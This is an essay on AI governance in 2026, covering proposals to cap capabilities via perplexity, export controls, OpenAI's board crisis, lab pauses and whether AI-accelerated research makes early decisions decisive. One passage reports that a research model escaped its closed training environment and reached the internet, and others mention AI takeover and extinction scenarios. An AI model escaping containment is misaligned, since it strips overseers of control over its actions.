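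In 2026 people inside the companies began to make such claims themselves. By 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of them anonymously, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (2026). In September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Alignment means making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend.

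In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

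The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

If a model gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, their product is 1/1,024 and the perplexity is about 5.7. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 5.7 equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that publishing them gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood.

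Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), which published Anthropic's figures too and offered to work on shared measures. But he pointed out that the yardstick covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to write code, solve scientific problems and behave as an assistant. He argued that it therefore misses much of what makes models capable, that laboratories could easily game it, and that a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

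Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much AI progress would continue under a cap on pretraining perplexity. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download, general ability at the same pretraining perplexity improved about 52 percent as fast as that of the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the result carries over to the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap by itself would delay progress, at most halving its speed.

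In September, OpenAI called for international standards, shared measurements and incident reports in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. It has not proposed anything like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, which were meant to draw in unwilling countries.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age. Several examine the years from 1944 to 1951, when governments seriously discussed handing dangerous nuclear work to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the best-known plan, by one account because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came later, after the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in it. American companies that lead in AI and propose to freeze its development can expect similar suspicion from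 China.

### Arguments that no single decision will settle it

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against the idea that a single moment will decide AI's future. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products, and both from the slower spread of those products through the economy. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity because owners had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. If AI spreads in the same way, its effects will arrive over decades, and people will have many chances to correct mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer policies that help society absorb shocks to drastic measures such as restricting AI to a few licensed developers, which they think would create single points of failure.

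*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a later joint article by the two sides, says that an AI able to do everything the best human experts can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether such a system is near, and about how much slow adoption would matter if the first heavy user of AI were an AI company, which could let an AI write its code without rebuilding a factory.

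Makrehchi (2025) argues in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that societies eventually absorbed every great technological change, including printing, industrialisation and nuclear weapons, through new rules and institutions. He expects the same of AI's ordinary effects but allows for irreversible "one-way doors", such as AI systems that act on their own without sharing human goals.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three texts: an essay by MIRI on the danger of extinction, the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and a statement by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies current harms. It concludes that all three viewpoints present AI's path as predetermined and so narrow the policies that people consider. The first two do leave little room for a middle course. But MIRI wants governments to halt development, which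 makes sense only if they can, and Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves write that DAIR doesn't treat AI as inevitable. Three texts are also a small basis for conclusions about whole movements.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises scenarios in which AI slowly takes control from people who never resist. He expects protest, political conflict, lock-in and differences between countries to make the path branch or reverse more than once. Expectations can also be self-fulfilling. A solvent bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and governments that believe one country will win everything may start the race they fear. A false claim that a moment is pivotal could therefore change decisions as much as a true one.

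Jedlička and Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, both reject the idea that AI's course is inevitable, but they don't attribute it to one decisive moment either. Fletcher and Khan look for "leverage nodes", small changes in the history of today's AI systems that had large effects later, and for dead ends that show what else could have become dominant. They also describe how definitions can become contested once money depends on them. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft attached consequences to a declaration of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human ability across most work, which gave both companies reasons to keep the term vague. Limits on how far AI may exceed human ability would create the same temptation to keep definitions vague.

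### Five decisions from 2022 to 2026

Governments and companies have already taken several decisions that people called turning points.

| Date | Decision | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China | In force, with many changes |
| 17 November 2023 | OpenAI's board dismisses Altman | Reversed within five days |
| 12 June 2026 | The Commerce Department forces Anthropic to withdraw two models | Ended on 1 July |
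| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI announces a pause in some reinforcement learning | Planned for two weeks |
| 20 September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models | Ended on 1 October |

A few years is too short to tell a delay from a redirection, but some effects can be measured, such as a change in the overall pace of improvement. The research group Epoch AI combines models' scores on many tests into one index. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and with a greater focus on reinforcement learning. None of the five decisions is an obvious cause of it.

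US export controls introduced in October 2022 barred American companies from selling China the best AI chips, or the machines for making them, without a licence. Chipmakers adapted at once, and Nvidia, the main supplier, sold China a slower version of its leading chip until the government tightened the rules a year later. In 2025 the Trump administration blocked a later version, allowed it again within months, and in December agreed to let Nvidia sell a much better chip.

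Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without American chip export controls, because no comparable country was exempt from them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, which suggests that the controls slowed his company. DeepSeek nevertheless trained a model that rivalled American ones on about 2,000 of the slower chips. The controls have probably delayed Chinese AI by some months and encouraged China to build its own chips. An earlier American government had already restricted sales to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC, so some form of chip control was likely whoever held office in 2022.

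Four of the six members of OpenAI's board voted to remove Sam Altman as CEO, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. One fewer vote would have split the board evenly. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him. The board reinstated Altman, and most of its members left.

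A law firm that investigated the episode for OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development, though many people had seen it as a contest between safety and speed. If the old board had held out, much of the staff would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft. The reversal had a clearer effect on who governs OpenAI, because it showed that employees and an investor could overrule a board whose legal duty was to the company's charitable mission. This made a second attempt less likely.

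In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, three days after the company launched a new generation. The models became available again 19 days after the order. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the president's June order on AI testing disclaims any licensing requirement and calls for a voluntary framework. Under that framework, the government may have access to top models for up to 30 days before release.

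There is no sign that the order slowed Anthropic's research. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in the autumn that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate. The framework may have a more lasting effect than the withdrawal. If every company waited 30 days, each model would reach the public up to a month later, but the interval between models would stay the same. If the government used the wait to refuse releases, it could affect which systems people get to use. Outsiders can't judge how likely that is, because in early November the administration was refusing to release details of the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

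Axios reported OpenAI's August pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). The September pause came after a research model escaped its closed training environment and gained limited access to the internet. The day after that pause began, OpenAI published its call for international standards. Altman and Brockman later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but they gave no figure.

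The two pauses together lasted less than four weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra between them, in early September, and a stronger version by November, so any delay was short. The changes to procedure may last longer. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. These are one company's practices, and it could drop them as easily as it adopted them. They resemble the laboratory practices biologists learned after Asilomar more than a change in what anyone builds.

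### Whether AI is different

None of these decisions has visibly changed AI's course so far. Supporters of pivotal-moment claims can answer that the important decisions are still to come, and that AI differs from the earlier technologies in ways that will make those decisions matter more.

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest public AI models. An agreement among them could in principle cover the most advanced work in the field, whereas recombinant DNA was within reach of thousands of laboratories. But the three compete closely, so if one stopped, the other two could continue. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are only some months behind. If all three companies stopped and China did not, others could reach the same level in perhaps a year, as long as they did not depend on copying the leaders.

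Secrecy is unlikely to protect a lead for long. Hatz describes Ord's finding that Soviet spies undermined the security of the American atomic bomb project, so a careful leader could have counted on little extra time. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect China could probably steal the method for training a very advanced model, and maybe the model itself.

**Concentrated chip supply.** One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. A handful of governments could therefore restrict the supply, much as they restrict the uranium and plutonium needed for bombs. No legislature had comparable power over typewriters or video recorders. China's experience since 2022 shows that governments can restrict the supply, but not completely. Their power also weakens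 as developers get more out of each chip. A METR staff member, in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, writes that better efficiency, as distinct from more computing power, accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

The strongest reason to expect early decisions to matter is that AI that speeds up AI research could create increasing returns of the kind in Arthur's model. Suppose AI doubles the leading company's research speed and multiplies its rival's by 1.5. Over a year, the leader does 24 months of work at the old speed and the rival does 18, so a lead of two months' work grows to eight. A decision that slowed the leader at the start would then have a growing effect.

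METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate plausible for Anthropic and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's central estimate of 2 that AI alone gives a speed-up of about 1.7 (2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74). The bottom of METR's range gives only 1.2. A speed-up of 1.7 would be five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was under 4 percent in the group's own model. The group now expects that in 2027 a company would rather keep its AI researchers than its human ones, unless somebody deliberately slows development.

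Other measures are less dramatic. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75 percent in July. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress, and that about 88 percent of code changes still needed human steering or contributions. It attributed the unusually high score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google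 DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The October report is the better evidence for the period it covers because it rests on a steady internal index, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking more loosely about recent releases. Anthropic may also be further along than Google. Makrehchi suggests that a break with the past would show up as AI systems improving their own training without human oversight, which neither company has reported. A growing lead would be a second sign, but so far no leader has pulled away from rivals and open-weight developers.

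If an AI killed everyone or a small group took permanent control, nobody could reverse the result. Makrehchi's observation that societies absorbed every earlier change is weak reassurance, because nobody would be left to record a change that destroyed their society. The reversals in the table are no guide to an irreversible step, because the people involved in them could still change their minds.

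When a step is irreversible, one developer can also settle the outcome for everyone by taking it, but holding back alone changes little. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of taking a fatal step. The chance that at least one does is about 40 percent. If one developer firmly decides never to take it, the chance falls only to about 37 percent. If all ten agreed on a rule that cut each one's risk to 1 percent, the total would fall below 10 percent.
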